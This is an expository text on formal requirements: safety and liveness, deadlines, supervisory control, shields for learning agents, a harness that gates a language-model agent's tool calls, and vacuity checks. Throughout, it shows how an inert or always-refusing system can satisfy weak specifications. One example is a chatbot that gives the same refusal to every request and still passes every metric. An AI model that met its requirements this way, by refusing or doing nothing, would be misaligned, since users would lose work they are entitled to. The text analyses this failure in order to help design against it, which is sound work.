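P is a liveness property if every finite record α has a continuation β such that αβ is in P. Even if robot 1 has waited a million steps, a grant at the next step would still meet the requirement, so no finite record can violate it.

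The definition of liveness allows any continuation, including ones the system can't produce. A controller with a burnt-out power supply will never grant anything, but the requirement G(r₁ → F g₁) is still a liveness property because the classification doesn't depend on the machine.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, the safety part P̄ contains every trace whose finite beginnings each have some continuation in P. The liveness part L contains every trace that is in P or outside P̄. A trace in both P̄ and L must be in P, because every other trace in L is outside P̄.

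We still have to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite record α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, α is beyond repair, so all its continuations lie outside P̄ and therefore in L. Alpern and Schneider's proof instead uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets.

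For example, a program may be required to stop with the right answer. The safety part of this requirement is that it never stops with a wrong answer, and the liveness part is that it stops. A program that runs forever without answering meets only the safety part.

The theorem does not imply that the liveness part requires useful work. For example, the liveness property F G(¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂) requires the controller to stop granting requests permanently at some point, and the inert controller satisfies it. Convergence to 0 in the leaking tank is also a liveness property, and it happens with the pump off.

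Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has at least two states, a and b. One is "P holds, or the system eventually stays in state a forever", and the other is the same with b. Any finite record can continue with a forever or with b forever, so both are liveness properties. No trace can end in both ways, so a trace that meets both requirements must satisfy P. An author could therefore write the ban on double grants as two liveness requirements, so someone judging a specification shouldn't rely on the label "liveness".

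### Deadlines

Suppose the engineer replaces "eventually" with "within three steps":

G(r₁ → (g₁ ∨ X g₁ ∨ XX g₁ ∨ XXX g₁))

If robot 1 makes a request at step 0 and has no grant by step 3, a later grant can't undo the violation. The requirement is therefore a safety property, and the inert controller violates it.

This contradicts a common rule of thumb. Lamport writes in his commentary on *Proving Possibility Properties* that "the trivial system that does nothing implements any safety property". He says this because, in his logic, repeating a state never changes whether a trace meets a requirement, so a system that may start in some state may also stay in it for any finite number of steps. If no finite delay violates a safety property, an infinite delay doesn't either, because any violation would have to occur at a specific step.

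Alpern and Schneider do count steps. They give the example of requiring that the value of x differ in any two successive states, which is a safety property by their definition but not by Lamport's. A system that does nothing violates this requirement immediately. Lamport's logic can express deadlines if the specification includes a clock, but when nothing happens in the system, the clock can stop too, and the deadline is never reached. Specifications with a clock must therefore also require that time can always advance.

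*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) discusses the same shift. Requiring that a response eventually comes is a classic liveness property, but requiring that it comes within a fixed time is much more like a safety property, because time keeps advancing.

Inaction can also violate a safety property that has no deadline. In the leaking tank, "the level never falls below half a metre" is a prohibition, and the controller violates it by leaving the pump off. An inert controller is sure to meet a safety property only if the property forbids particular actions by the controller and sets no deadline for any other actions.

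### Reaching a goal and avoiding harm

Temporal logic can express the control criteria too. Forward invariance, a safety property, is G(x ∈ C). Convergence to x_e, a liveness property, means F G(‖x − x_e‖ < ε) holds for every tolerance ε > 0.

A reach-avoid requirement asks for both, that the system reach a goal and stay out of an unsafe set. For the delivery robot with a customer's door at 40 metres and stairs at 50, it could be

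G(x ≤ 50) ∧ F(|x − 40| ≤ 0.5).

The robot that stays in its dock meets the requirement about the stairs but fails the one about the door. The same is true of a robot that a safety filter has trapped behind a pillar, if its goal is on the other side.

The half-metre tolerance is necessary. Under the controller u = −(x − 40), a robot that leaves the dock comes within half a metre of the door after about 4.4 minutes. It converges to the door but never reaches exactly 40 metres, so it fails F(x = 40).

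Another way to write a reach-avoid requirement uses the sign U (until). The formula p U q means that q eventually happens and that p is true at every step before it. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness but the intersection of one of each. For the robot, the formula would be

(x ≤ 50) U (|x − 40| ≤ 0.5).

This version places no limits on the robot once it has reached the door. Under u = −(x − 60), the robot comes within half a metre of the door after 1.07 minutes, drives past it at about 20 metres a minute and goes over the stairs at 1.79 minutes. It meets the "until" requirement but fails the version with G(x ≤ 50).

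Neither version requires the robot to stop at the door or hand over a parcel. If the owner wants deliveries, the goal should be "the customer has the parcel". For a robot that works all day, the requirement becomes G(order → F delivered).

### Requirements that something stays possible

Sometimes a specifier doesn't want an event to happen but wants it to remain possible. An operator may never need to reset a machine, yet should always be able to. The formula for this is

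AG EF reset,

where A means "on every possible future" and E "on at least one possible future". From every state that the machine can reach, some course of events must lead to a reset.

No requirement on single traces can express AG EF reset. Suppose a machine runs until an operator presses a reset button, which the operator may do at any step or never. On one of its traces, the operator never presses the button and the machine runs forever. An identical machine without the button has only this trace. The second machine therefore meets any requirement that all traces of the first machine meet, but only the first machine satisfies AG EF reset.

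Lamport shows how to prove such a claim about a given system with ordinary reasoning about traces: one shows that from any point the system can reach, some continuation leads to the desired event. In his example, two counters x and y start at 0. Each step changes x by 1 in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by 1. It is always possible for y to become 17. From x = 3 and y = 20, for instance, three steps bring x to 0 and three more bring y to 17. But the system may also raise x forever, and then y never changes again.

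Lamport doubts that anyone should require a finished system merely to make something possible. His commentary considers the claim that a bank's customer should be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. That is possible even for someone without an account, if a meteorite of the right size hits the machine. The real requirement is that a customer who presses the right buttons receives the money, which is a liveness property. Lamport accepts possibility only as a check on the mathematical model, which would be wrong if it left the customer no way to press a button.

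Lamport is right about the cash machine, and a reset button needs the corresponding requirement G(press → F reset). But a machine that keeps everyone away from its button meets this requirement, because nobody ever presses it. Lamport's check covers events that the system can't prevent. If the controlled system is a robot that could park across the door of the control room, its behaviour affects whether the operator can still reach the button, so AG EF press is a requirement on the system. A stricter alternative is that the operator can press the button at every moment, without first waiting for anything. As Lamport notes, a requirement of this type is a safety property.

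Requiring only that an event be possible is a weak demand, because it ignores how likely the event is and how long it takes. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on slot machines and can still lose a hundred. A controller that could grant a request at every step but never does also meets this requirement. If chance, people and the environment allow only one future from each state, EF means the same as F.

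Engineers who design factory controllers often require this kind of possibility, which they call nonblocking. In *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability*, Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues (2017) contrast nonblocking with the stronger guarantee that the system will return to a desired state infinitely often.

### How agreement protocols exclude the trivial answer

Designers of distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, found decades ago that a system can meet its stated requirements and still be useless. Suppose several machines each start with a value of 0 or 1 and must agree on one, for example to record a bank transfer (1) or discard it (0). Two natural requirements are that no two machines decide differently and that every working machine eventually decides. A protocol in which every machine always decides 0 meets both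 requirements, but the bank never records a transfer.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) rules this out by requiring that both 0 and 1 be possible decisions, though perhaps from different starting values. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) likewise explains the usual validity condition as a way to exclude protocols that decide "No" whatever the machines start with.

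The condition of Fischer and colleagues is a weak possibility requirement, since it requires only that both decisions be possible. A protocol in which every machine adopts the opposite of machine 1's value meets it, even though the machines all decide 0 when they all start with 1. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) uses a stronger condition, that the machines may choose only a value that one of them has proposed. This is a safety property, and the protocol above violates it.

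Fischer and colleagues prove that if messages can take arbitrarily long and one machine may stop without warning, no protocol that meets their conditions can guarantee a decision. The proof depends on the requirement that both decisions be possible, which excludes the trivial protocol.

For some starting values, the decision must also depend on what happens during the run, such as the order in which messages arrive. To see why, suppose the starting values always determined the decision. Some lead to 0 and others to 1, so changing them one machine at a time would eventually flip the decision. The cases just before and after the flip differ only in one machine's value. If that machine stops before it sends anything, the others can't tell the two cases apart and must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that unlucky delays can postpone the decision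 forever. The argument doesn't apply to the protocol that always decides 0, because its decision never flips.

Agreement may still be possible in practice. It can be reached if more than half the machines work and none stops during the run. The paper also suggests other approaches, such as making assumptions about timing or requiring a decision only with probability 1.

*The Part-Time Parliament* (Lamport, 1998) introduces the Paxos protocol as the history of an imaginary Greek island whose legislators keep leaving the chamber. Each legislator records decrees in a ledger, and no two ledgers may contradict each other. Lamport notes that blank ledgers would satisfy this requirement, so he adds a progress condition. If a majority of the legislators are in the chamber and nobody enters or leaves for long enough, they pass any decree that one of them proposes, and every decree passed so far appears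 in the ledger of everyone present.

The progress condition guarantees progress only if there is a quiet period, while consistency holds however the legislators come and go. In an example from Lamport's 2001 account, two machines can keep overriding each other with higher-numbered proposals, so that no proposal ever succeeds. To guarantee progress, the machines have to elect a single proposer, and a reliable election needs either randomness or real time, such as timeouts.

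The same account also includes a harmless use of an empty answer. The machines agree on a numbered list of commands. After a failure, a new leader may have commands 1 to 135 and 138 to 140 but find no proposals for 136 and 137. It fills those two slots with commands that do nothing, so that the machines can carry out the later ones. This is good engineering, but "every slot in the list eventually holds a command" would be a poor measure of service, because a leader could satisfy it without carrying out any client's request.

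### Choosing the form of the requirement

An engineer who wants the lift controller to serve robot 1 has at least four forms of requirement to choose from.

| Requirement | What it excludes | What it still allows | What it takes to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual: every request gets a grant at some point | Ignoring a request forever | A wait of any finite length | A proof that relies on assumptions about progress; no log can show a violation |
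| Deadline: every request gets a grant within k steps | Any wait of more than k steps | Waits of up to k steps, even when the lift is free | Limits on load and delays; a log can show a violation |
| Possibility: from every state, a grant can still follow | Dead ends | A controller that could grant requests but never does | A model of all possible futures; a log of one run is not enough |
| Average rate: in the long run, at least 90% of requests get a grant | Ignoring most requests | Always ignoring the same 10% | A model of how often requests arrive, or a large sample |

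According to Alpern and Schneider, proofs of safety and liveness use different techniques. A safety proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break. A barrier function provides the invariant for a control system. A liveness proof needs a quantity that falls as the system makes progress and can't keep falling forever, such as robot 1's place in a queue. If robot 1 is fourth in line, it gets the lift after three other rides, provided that each robot eventually leaves the lift. Most proofs of eventual service need such an assumption, and the engineer has to make sure that the controller can't satisfy the requirement by making the assumption false.

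A deadline may be impossible to meet. If each ride takes two steps and two robots request one at the same time, one of them waits two steps, which is within a deadline of three. If three robots request a ride at once, the last one waits at least four steps under any controller. The deadline must then be longer, or the requirement must limit how many robots may request a ride at once. Long deadlines also make automatic checking harder. To check a deadline of 1,000 steps, a tool may have to track how long each robot has waited, and for two robots this can multiply the number of states by about a million.

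An average rate suits systems in which occasional failures are acceptable. But if robot 2 makes only 10% of the requests, a controller that never serves it can still grant 90% of all requests, so the specification should set a rate for each robot. An engineer also can't detect a violation of a long-run average from a finite log, because a controller that has ignored a million requests can still raise its average later. If the specification instead requires at least 90 grants in every block of 100 requests, with a deadline for each grant, it becomes a safety property, and a finite log is enough to detect a violation. Estimating a rate of about 90% to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,500 independent requests at 95% confidence.

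For most running systems, the deadline form is probably the best default, because it rules out a controller that does nothing and an ordinary log can reveal a violation. The eventual form is useful earlier, when engineers want to prove that a design can't leave anyone waiting forever but don't yet know how fast it will be. The possibility form is right for options that people should keep, such as a reset, but it shouldn't be the only requirement for work that the system has to do.

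The result in all four forms depends on what counts as a grant. Suppose an engineer writes the same requirements for a chatbot and lets g mean "the system has sent a reply". A model that immediately answers every request with the same refusal passes all four, with an average rate of 100%, and would still pass with a shorter deadline. A grant is easy to define for the lift, because a sensor can detect that the car is at the robot's floor with its doors open, but for the chatbot someone has to decide which replies give the user what they asked for.

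## Limiting what a safety mechanism may forbid

A deadline requires the lift controller to act, but a safety mechanism between the controller and the lift could still block every ride. The specification therefore needs a limit on what the safety mechanism may forbid. Supervisory control theory provides such a limit. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) sets out the theory for systems that change in separate steps, such as production lines and computer operating systems.

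### Events, marked states and supervisors

A discrete event system stays in one state until an event moves it to another. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe these events as abrupt and say that they may come at irregular, unknown times. A software team's release process is an example:

- "Start" leads from idle to testing.
- "Pass" leads from testing to passed, and "fail" from testing to failed.
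- "Deploy" leads from passed to released, but from failed to broken, where customers are using a version that failed its tests.
- "Roll back" leads from failed to idle.

A supervisor observes events and decides which may happen next, but it can disable only controllable events, here "start", "deploy" and "roll back". "Pass" and "fail" are uncontrollable, because nobody can forbid a test from failing. The designer lists the forbidden states, here "broken", and marks the states that count as completed.

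Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, give four objectives for a supervisor:

- Safety: everything the controlled system can do satisfies the requirements.
- Controllability: the supervisor never disables an uncontrollable event.
- Nonblocking: from every state that the controlled system can reach, it can still reach a marked state.
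- Maximal permissiveness: the supervisor forbids nothing that another supervisor meeting the first three objectives would allow.

In this setting, an inert supervisor disables every controllable event. It is safe unless uncontrollable events alone can take the system to a forbidden state, in which case no supervisor is safe, because every other one allows at least as much. Safety alone therefore never gives a reason to prefer a more useful supervisor to the inert one.

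### What nonblocking excludes

Suppose the team marks only the released state. A supervisor that disables "start" keeps the system safely in idle, but it is blocking because the system can never reach the released state. A nonblocking supervisor must allow "start", "deploy" after a pass and "roll back" after a failure. To be safe, it must also disable "deploy" after a failure. Only one behaviour meets these conditions, and it is the one the team wants.

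The team might reasonably mark the idle state as well, since a team with no work in progress has nothing left to finish. The inert supervisor is then nonblocking, because the system is already in a marked state and stays there. It therefore meets the first three objectives, as does the supervisor that forbids only deploying a failed version. Only the requirement of maximal permissiveness rules out the inert supervisor.

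Changing which states are marked can turn a blocking supervisor into a nonblocking one without changing what the supervisor does. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (Felli, Yadav and Sardina, 2016) describes a machine that must be dismantled when it breaks after a fixed number of repairs. A dismantled machine can't return to its marked state, so the supervisor that enforces this rule is blocking. If the designer also marks the dismantled state, the same supervisor is nonblocking. Anyone judging a claim that a system is nonblocking should therefore check whether the marked states include any in which the system has permanently stopped working.

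### Finding the most permissive supervisor

Maximal permissiveness would be an empty demand if two good supervisors could each allow something that the other forbids, with no supervisor allowing both. For these objectives that can't happen. Describe a behaviour as a set K of event sequences that also contains the beginnings of all its sequences. K is controllable if

s ∈ K and u uncontrollable and possible after s implies su ∈ K.

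The union of two controllable behaviours, K₁ and K₂, is also controllable. Any sequence s in the union is in at least one of them, say K₁. If an uncontrollable event u can follow s, then su is in K₁ and therefore in the union. By the same argument, the union of nonblocking behaviours is nonblocking, because a continuation that reaches a marked state within K₁ is also in the union. A union of safe behaviours contains no unsafe sequence. The union of all acceptable behaviours is therefore the largest acceptable behaviour.

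The largest behaviour may still contain very little. Reniers and Cai (2024) point out in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* that even the empty behaviour is controllable, because it contains no sequence that could violate the condition.

To find the largest behaviour for a system with finitely many states, an engineer starts with all the states that aren't forbidden and repeats two steps:

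1. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads out of the remaining set.
2. Remove every state from which no path within the remaining set leads to a marked state.

Removing a state in one step can mean that others must be removed in the other step, so the engineer alternates between the two until neither removes any more states. The supervisor then disables exactly the controllable events that lead out of the remaining set. Wonham and Ramadge show in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* that a finite sequence of such reductions yields the largest controllable behaviour when the languages involved are regular, meaning that finite-state machines can describe them.

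In the release process, neither step removes anything. The supervisor disables only "deploy" after a failure, because that event leads to the forbidden state.

Now suppose the team's tools have no "roll back". A failed version can then only become broken, so step 2 removes the failed state. An uncontrollable event can lead from testing to the failed state, so step 1 removes testing. If only the released state is marked, no path remains from idle to released, and step 2 removes idle too. The system starts in idle, so no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. If idle is marked, it stays, but the supervisor has to disable "start" permanently.

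| Marked states | Can the team roll back? | Inert supervisor | Most permissive safe and nonblocking supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Yes | Blocking | Forbids only deploying a failed version |
| Released and idle | Yes | Nonblocking | Forbids only deploying a failed version |
| Released | No | Blocking | Does not exist |
| Released and idle | No | Nonblocking | Is inert |

An inert result from this calculation proves that the team can't do the task safely with the process as built. The order of the removals also shows where the problem lies. The calculation removed the failed state first, so the remedy is to add a way out of that state, and a better supervisor would not help. Felli and colleagues get a similar result when they require their machine to run without ever breaking down. A breakdown is uncontrollable once the machine is on, so the best supervisor never switches it on.

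Listing all the states becomes impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the number of components. The algorithm of Claessen and colleagues instead works backwards from the forbidden states. If an uncontrollable event leads from some state to a forbidden one, the algorithm treats that state as forbidden too and adds conditions to the controllable events that lead into it. It handles only safety, so its result may be blocking.

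Another way to save effort is to compute a separate supervisor for each requirement, but Goorden and colleagues warn that the supervisors can conflict. For example, one supervisor might forbid deploying before the team has published its release notes, while another forbids publishing the notes before deployment. The team could do both under either supervisor alone, but can do neither when both apply. Engineers can check for such conflicts and sometimes resolve them with a coordinator, an additional supervisor that keeps the system out of states where the others would block it. A coordinator couldn't help in this example, because it can only add prohibitions. A specification with several safety mechanisms should therefore require that they be nonblocking together.

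### Permission without progress

A system may do nothing even if its supervisor forbids as little as possible. Reniers and Cai explain that in the standard theory, the supervisor determines which events may happen, and the system determines which of them does. If an AI agent controls the release process and never proposes "start", even the most permissive supervisor won't make the process start. Reniers and Cai add events that a supervisor can force, such as landing a plane, which an operator can bring about but can't prevent indefinitely. Their supervisor uses force only where an uncontrollable event would otherwise take the system outside its specification, so it doesn't make an idle system act either.

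An active system may also fail to finish. If every version fails its tests, the process repeats "start", "fail" and "roll back" forever, yet it remains nonblocking because a pass is always possible. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that has to visit either of two service areas but, under a nonblocking supervisor, can shuttle between two storage areas without limit. The paper therefore requires every path from an unmarked state to reach a marked one within N steps. It proves that a most permissive supervisor exists for this requirement too, if any supervisor can meet it.

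In the release process, no supervisor can meet such a bound if only the released state is marked, because the tests may fail any number of times. If idle is also marked, two steps are always enough, either "pass" and "deploy" or "fail" and "roll back". But then the inert supervisor also meets the bound, because it never leaves a marked state.

A liveness requirement without a bound may have no most permissive supervisor. Suppose idle is marked and the team wants a guarantee that testing eventually stops. A supervisor that allows at most ten starts provides it, as does one that allows eleven or any other fixed number. A supervisor that allowed every finite number of starts could never disable "start", so it would also allow testing to go on forever. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (Jiao, Zhang and Cai, 2021) traces the difficulty to a property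 that supervisors of endless behaviour need and that unions don't preserve. Someone who writes a liveness requirement may therefore have to choose a bound.

### Shields for learned agents

A shield does a similar job for an agent that has learned its behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Its algorithm builds a shield from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the environment. The agent proposes an action, and the shield either passes it on or, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, overrides it with an alternative that satisfies the specification.

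The shield requires the set W of states from which it can prevent violations forever, whatever the environment does. An action is acceptable if every state it could lead to is in W. Under the minimal-interference condition, the shield must not change any acceptable action. In the release process, a shield that replaces "deploy" with "roll back" after a failed test meets the condition. Replacing every "start" with "wait" would be just as safe but would violate the condition, because starting the tests never makes a bad release unavoidable.

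Minimal interference doesn't imply nonblocking. If the team can't roll back, a failed version can wait forever without breaking any safety rule. A minimally interfering shield therefore lets the agent start, and the process gets stuck if the tests fail. A nonblocking supervisor for the same process never lets the agent start, because nonblocking rules out any possibility of getting stuck, however unlikely. If 95% of versions pass, the process produces a release 95% of the time under the shield and never under the supervisor, so the owner may well prefer the shield.

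Because a shield can replace an action, it can also make an idle agent move. *Verification-Guided Shielding* gives the example of a rule against taking the same action in three consecutive states. If that action is "wait", the shield has to replace it at least every third time. The agent could still wait twice, take a pointless step, and repeat.

In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario, and shielding improved learning in most cases. This is good evidence that a well-built shield needn't make an agent useless. The method's main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The experiments cover only tasks for which such a model was available.

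### An AI agent's tool calls

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies supervisory control to agents built on language models. The agent proposes tool calls, such as running tests or deploying software, and a supervisor outside the language model allows or refuses each one. The system keeps track of what has already happened. Each deployment uses up one approval, so deployments can never outnumber approvals. Tool results and human decisions count as uncontrollable.

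Gu and Zhu's main example is a more detailed release process, in which an incident can freeze all releases at any time and publishing during a freeze is forbidden. In one version, a rollout finishes automatically once the agent starts it. An incident could occur before it finishes, so every safe supervisor has to forbid the start, and no release ever goes out. When Gu and Zhu let the supervisor control the human review, the computed supervisor kept the process nonblocking by forbidding the reviewer to approve anything. When they treated the review and the test results as uncontrollable, no safe and nonblocking supervisor existed.

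They repaired the process by splitting the rollout into two steps, the last of which, "publish", the supervisor can refuse. The most permissive supervisor then allows 30 of the 32 reachable states, and the agent can deploy. As with the missing "roll back", the calculation showed that the fault was in the process.

### When refusals have a cost

In the classical theory, a disabled event doesn't happen. A language-model agent receives a refusal as an error and may propose another action, which takes another call to the model. Gu and Zhu measure how much a supervisor hinders the agent by the expected total cost of a run. Each refusal adds 1 to the total and each admitted action adds c, a number from 0 to 1. With c = 0 the total is the number of refusals, and with c = 1 it is the number of calls. The designer can also add a cost that depends on how the run ends.

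By this measure, the most permissive supervisor can be far worse than a stricter one. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly or take a side step first. At the start, it proposes the side step with probability a and the direct route with probability 1 − a. After the side step, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b and the route to the finish with probability 1 − b.

The side step is safe, so the most permissive supervisor allows it and refuses only the forbidden action. The expected number of calls is

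1 + a/(1 − b).

A stricter supervisor refuses the side step, and the agent tries again until it proposes the direct route. This takes an average of 1/(1 − a) calls. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the agent needs an average of 51 calls under the most permissive supervisor and 2 under the stricter one. As b approaches 1, the first number grows without limit while the second stays at 2. If the agent is limited to ten calls, it uses them all without finishing in 46% of runs under the most permissive supervisor and in 0.1% under the stricter one.

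Refusing less at any single state never increases the number of calls during that visit. The stricter supervisor still saves calls overall because it keeps the agent away from a state where the agent would make many proposals that the supervisor has to refuse. Similarly, the filter on the robot trapped behind the pillar made the smallest possible change at each instant and still left the robot stuck.

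Gu and Zhu then characterise the supervisor that hinders the agent least. Let J(x) be the lowest expected remaining cost from state x that any safe and nonblocking supervisor can achieve. The best supervisor refuses an otherwise permitted action from x to y exactly when

c + J(y) > 1 + J(x).

The left side is the cost of admitting the action, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and waiting for another proposal. The proof first shows that allowing one more action at a single state changes the expected cost to a weighted average of the old cost and c + J(y) − 1, so the cost falls only if c + J(y) − 1 is below the old cost. The supervisor can therefore judge each action separately. Standard results on shortest paths with random steps then show that J exists and is unique. In the example with c = 1, J is 100 after the side step and 2 at the start, so the rule refuses the side step.

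The rule needs an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. Because the rule only removes permissions from a supervisor that is already safe, a bad estimate can make the supervisor slow but not unsafe. For example, if the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 but the designer believes they are 0.5 and 0.99, the rule forbids the side step and the agent needs 100 calls instead of 2.

In the release process, the agent has to run tests and a security scan, in either order. Gu and Zhu assume that usually 15% of its proposals are unusable and that it otherwise chooses evenly among the available actions. Before either check, it therefore proposes the tests and the scan with probability 0.425 each. After the scan, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. After the tests, however, it asks to deploy too early with probability h and otherwise proposes the scan.

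Suppose the agent proposes the tests first. If the supervisor admits them, the agent needs 1/(1 − h) further proposals on average to get to the scan. If the supervisor refuses, the agent needs 1/0.425 proposals to get to the scan and then 1/0.85 to get to the tests, which makes 60/17, or about 3.5. Refusing is better when

1/(1 − h) > 60/17, that is, h > 43/60,

or about 0.72. Above this threshold, the best supervisor makes the scan run first. This saves about 3 refusals per run at h = 0.9 and about 23 at h = 0.98. If the agent asks too early equally often after either check, fixing the order saves nothing.

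The cost of each ending should be chosen as carefully as the states to mark. Gu and Zhu count a run as finished when the agent completes the task or stops without acting. Suppose an agent proposes to begin a task or to stop, each with probability 0.5, and the task takes five more calls. If stopping costs nothing and c = 1, J is 2 at the start and 5 after beginning, so the rule blocks the agent from beginning. The supervisor that hinders the agent least by this measure therefore keeps it from doing any work. Setting the cost of stopping to at least 3 prevents this.

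The unbounded ratio is a mathematical result, but how much real agents would gain is unknown. Gu and Zhu chose the probabilities for illustration and assumed that a refused agent draws its next proposal from the same distribution. A real agent may learn from the refusal, repeat itself or give up. Gu and Zhu also assumed that the agent doesn't know what the supervisor would permit, but an agent that knew this could avoid many refusals. In their simulations, the agent was a script that never gave up after a refusal. It completed every task, with about 1.5 refusals of harmless but premature proposals per run.

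### Dependence on the model

A supervisor's guarantee applies to the model, so engineers have to show that it carries over to the real system. Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over under four assumptions. The model must start in a state that matches the real one. Every real action or event must change the system as the model predicts. Every state that the model doesn't forbid must be safe in the real system. Finally, every consequential action must pass through the supervisor, and every relevant outside event must reach it. They also show that safety can fail if any one of these assumptions is false. They consider the interface that translates the agent's text into events in the model the most likely source of errors.

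The theorem covers only safety. Guaranteeing that the real system can still finish its work requires further assumptions, such as that the agent will eventually propose each permitted action. If the agent never proposes the security scan, the release stays unfinished, even though the process is nonblocking in the model.

The model also limits what counts as harm. Gu and Zhu's supervisor controls which actions happen, in what order and how often, and leaves their content to other checks. In the team's release process, "passed" means only that the tests found no fault. If the tests miss a fault, the supervisor allows the deployment. The model then records a completed task, even though customers receive a faulty version.

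## Checking that a specification is not met for the wrong reason

A supervisor's guarantee depends on its model, and a faulty model can make a requirement too easy to meet. Suppose an engineer models the lift that two robots share and accidentally leaves out the event in which robot 1 calls it. Every controller, even the inert controller, then meets the requirement that each request from robot 1 eventually gets a grant, because the model contains no such requests. This is called vacuous satisfaction, meaning that a specification is met but part of it has no effect on the verdict. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) point out in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that such a pass can hide real problems in the model.

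### Replacing part of the formula

In the late 1990s, Beer and colleagues at IBM proposed a test for vacuity, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much larger class of formulas. For the requirement G(r₁ → F g₁), where r₁ is a request from robot 1 and g₁ is a grant, the test works as follows.

1. Confirm that the system meets the formula.
2. Pick one part and replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to meet. For F g₁ this is "false", and for the condition r₁ it is "true".
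3. Check the system against the new formula. If the system still passes, the part has no effect, because any other replacement would give a formula that is at most as hard to meet.
4. If the system fails, the tool returns a trace that violates the new formula. This trace still meets the original formula, and it shows the replaced part making a difference. Beer and colleagues call it an interesting witness.

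Replacing F g₁ with "false" gives G(r₁ → false), which means robot 1 never makes a request. The faulty model of the lift meets this formula, so its original pass was vacuous. A correct model fails it, and the witness might be a trace in which robot 1 requests the lift at step 0 and gets it at step 2.

Replacing r₁ with "true" gives G F g₁, which means that robot 1 gets the lift again and again whether it asks or not. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes a controller that behaves this way, giving two processes access in turn and ignoring their requests. In the lift, it would send an empty car up and down all day. Whether that matters depends on what the owner wants, so a vacuous pass is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. In hardware design, however, Beer and colleagues reported that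 about 20% of formulas passed trivially in the first checks of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment.

Some formulas are vacuous for every system. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise the requirement that a car's speed v goes over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

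F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100)),

where the brackets give times in seconds. A parked car meets this formula, because v > 100 is false at the start and an implication with a false condition is true. So does every other car. To violate the formula, a car would have to be above 100 at every moment of the first 30 seconds and yet, counting from each of those moments, drop to 100 or below within 20 seconds. But a car that stays above 100 for the first 30 seconds has stayed above it for 20 seconds from the start. The user should have written "and" instead of the arrow.

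The same paper extends the vacuity check to recorded test runs. If robot 1 makes a request in only 20 of 1,000 runs, the other 980 meet the requirement but provide no evidence that the controller answers requests. A test report should therefore give the number of runs in which the condition occurred.

### Winning by breaking the assumptions

A controller can also cause the vacuity itself, by making an assumption in its specification false. Synthesis tools build a controller automatically from a specification, usually of the form "assumptions → guarantees", where the assumptions describe how the environment behaves and the guarantees describe what the controller must achieve. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare such a controller to a football coach who promises to win a match provided none of the players gets hurt. The coach can keep the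 promise by winning, or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

Their formal example uses the sign W (weak until). The formula p W q means that p is true at every step before q first happens, or forever if q never happens. The specification is

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The specification assumes that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant at the next step.

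A controller that never grants anything meets this specification. If the environment makes no requests, or makes only one, the first assumption is false. If it makes another request before receiving a grant, the second assumption is false. The assumptions therefore never all hold, and the implication is true on every trace.

The replacement test detects when a controller meets a specification only because the assumptions fail. Replacing the guarantee with "false" leaves a formula that is true exactly when the assumptions fail, and the controller that never grants anything still meets it. A useful controller would violate this formula, and the test would produce a witness on which all the assumptions hold and every request gets its grant.

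Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesised system:

- **Be Correct.** The guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do. The controller that never grants anything achieves this goal.
- **Don't be Lazy.** The system meets its guarantees as well as it can even when an assumption fails. An air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals should not stop serving every plane when there are 101.
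- **Never Give Up.** If no system can meet the guarantees against every possible environment, the system still meets them when the environment's behaviour allows it. An ordinary synthesis tool reports only that the specification is unrealizable and builds nothing.
- **Cooperate.** The system lets the environment keep the assumptions, or helps it to do so.

Standard synthesis addresses only the first goal. It counts a trace as bad only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail, and treats all other traces as equally good. Bloem and colleagues argue that each alternative they review also falls short of at least one goal.

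One alternative is GR(1), a class of specifications that allows efficient synthesis. It requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. In the example, the environment makes a request and then waits, so it hasn't broken the rule against repeating requests. The controller must therefore grant the request at the next step, and can no longer satisfy the specification by withholding the grant.

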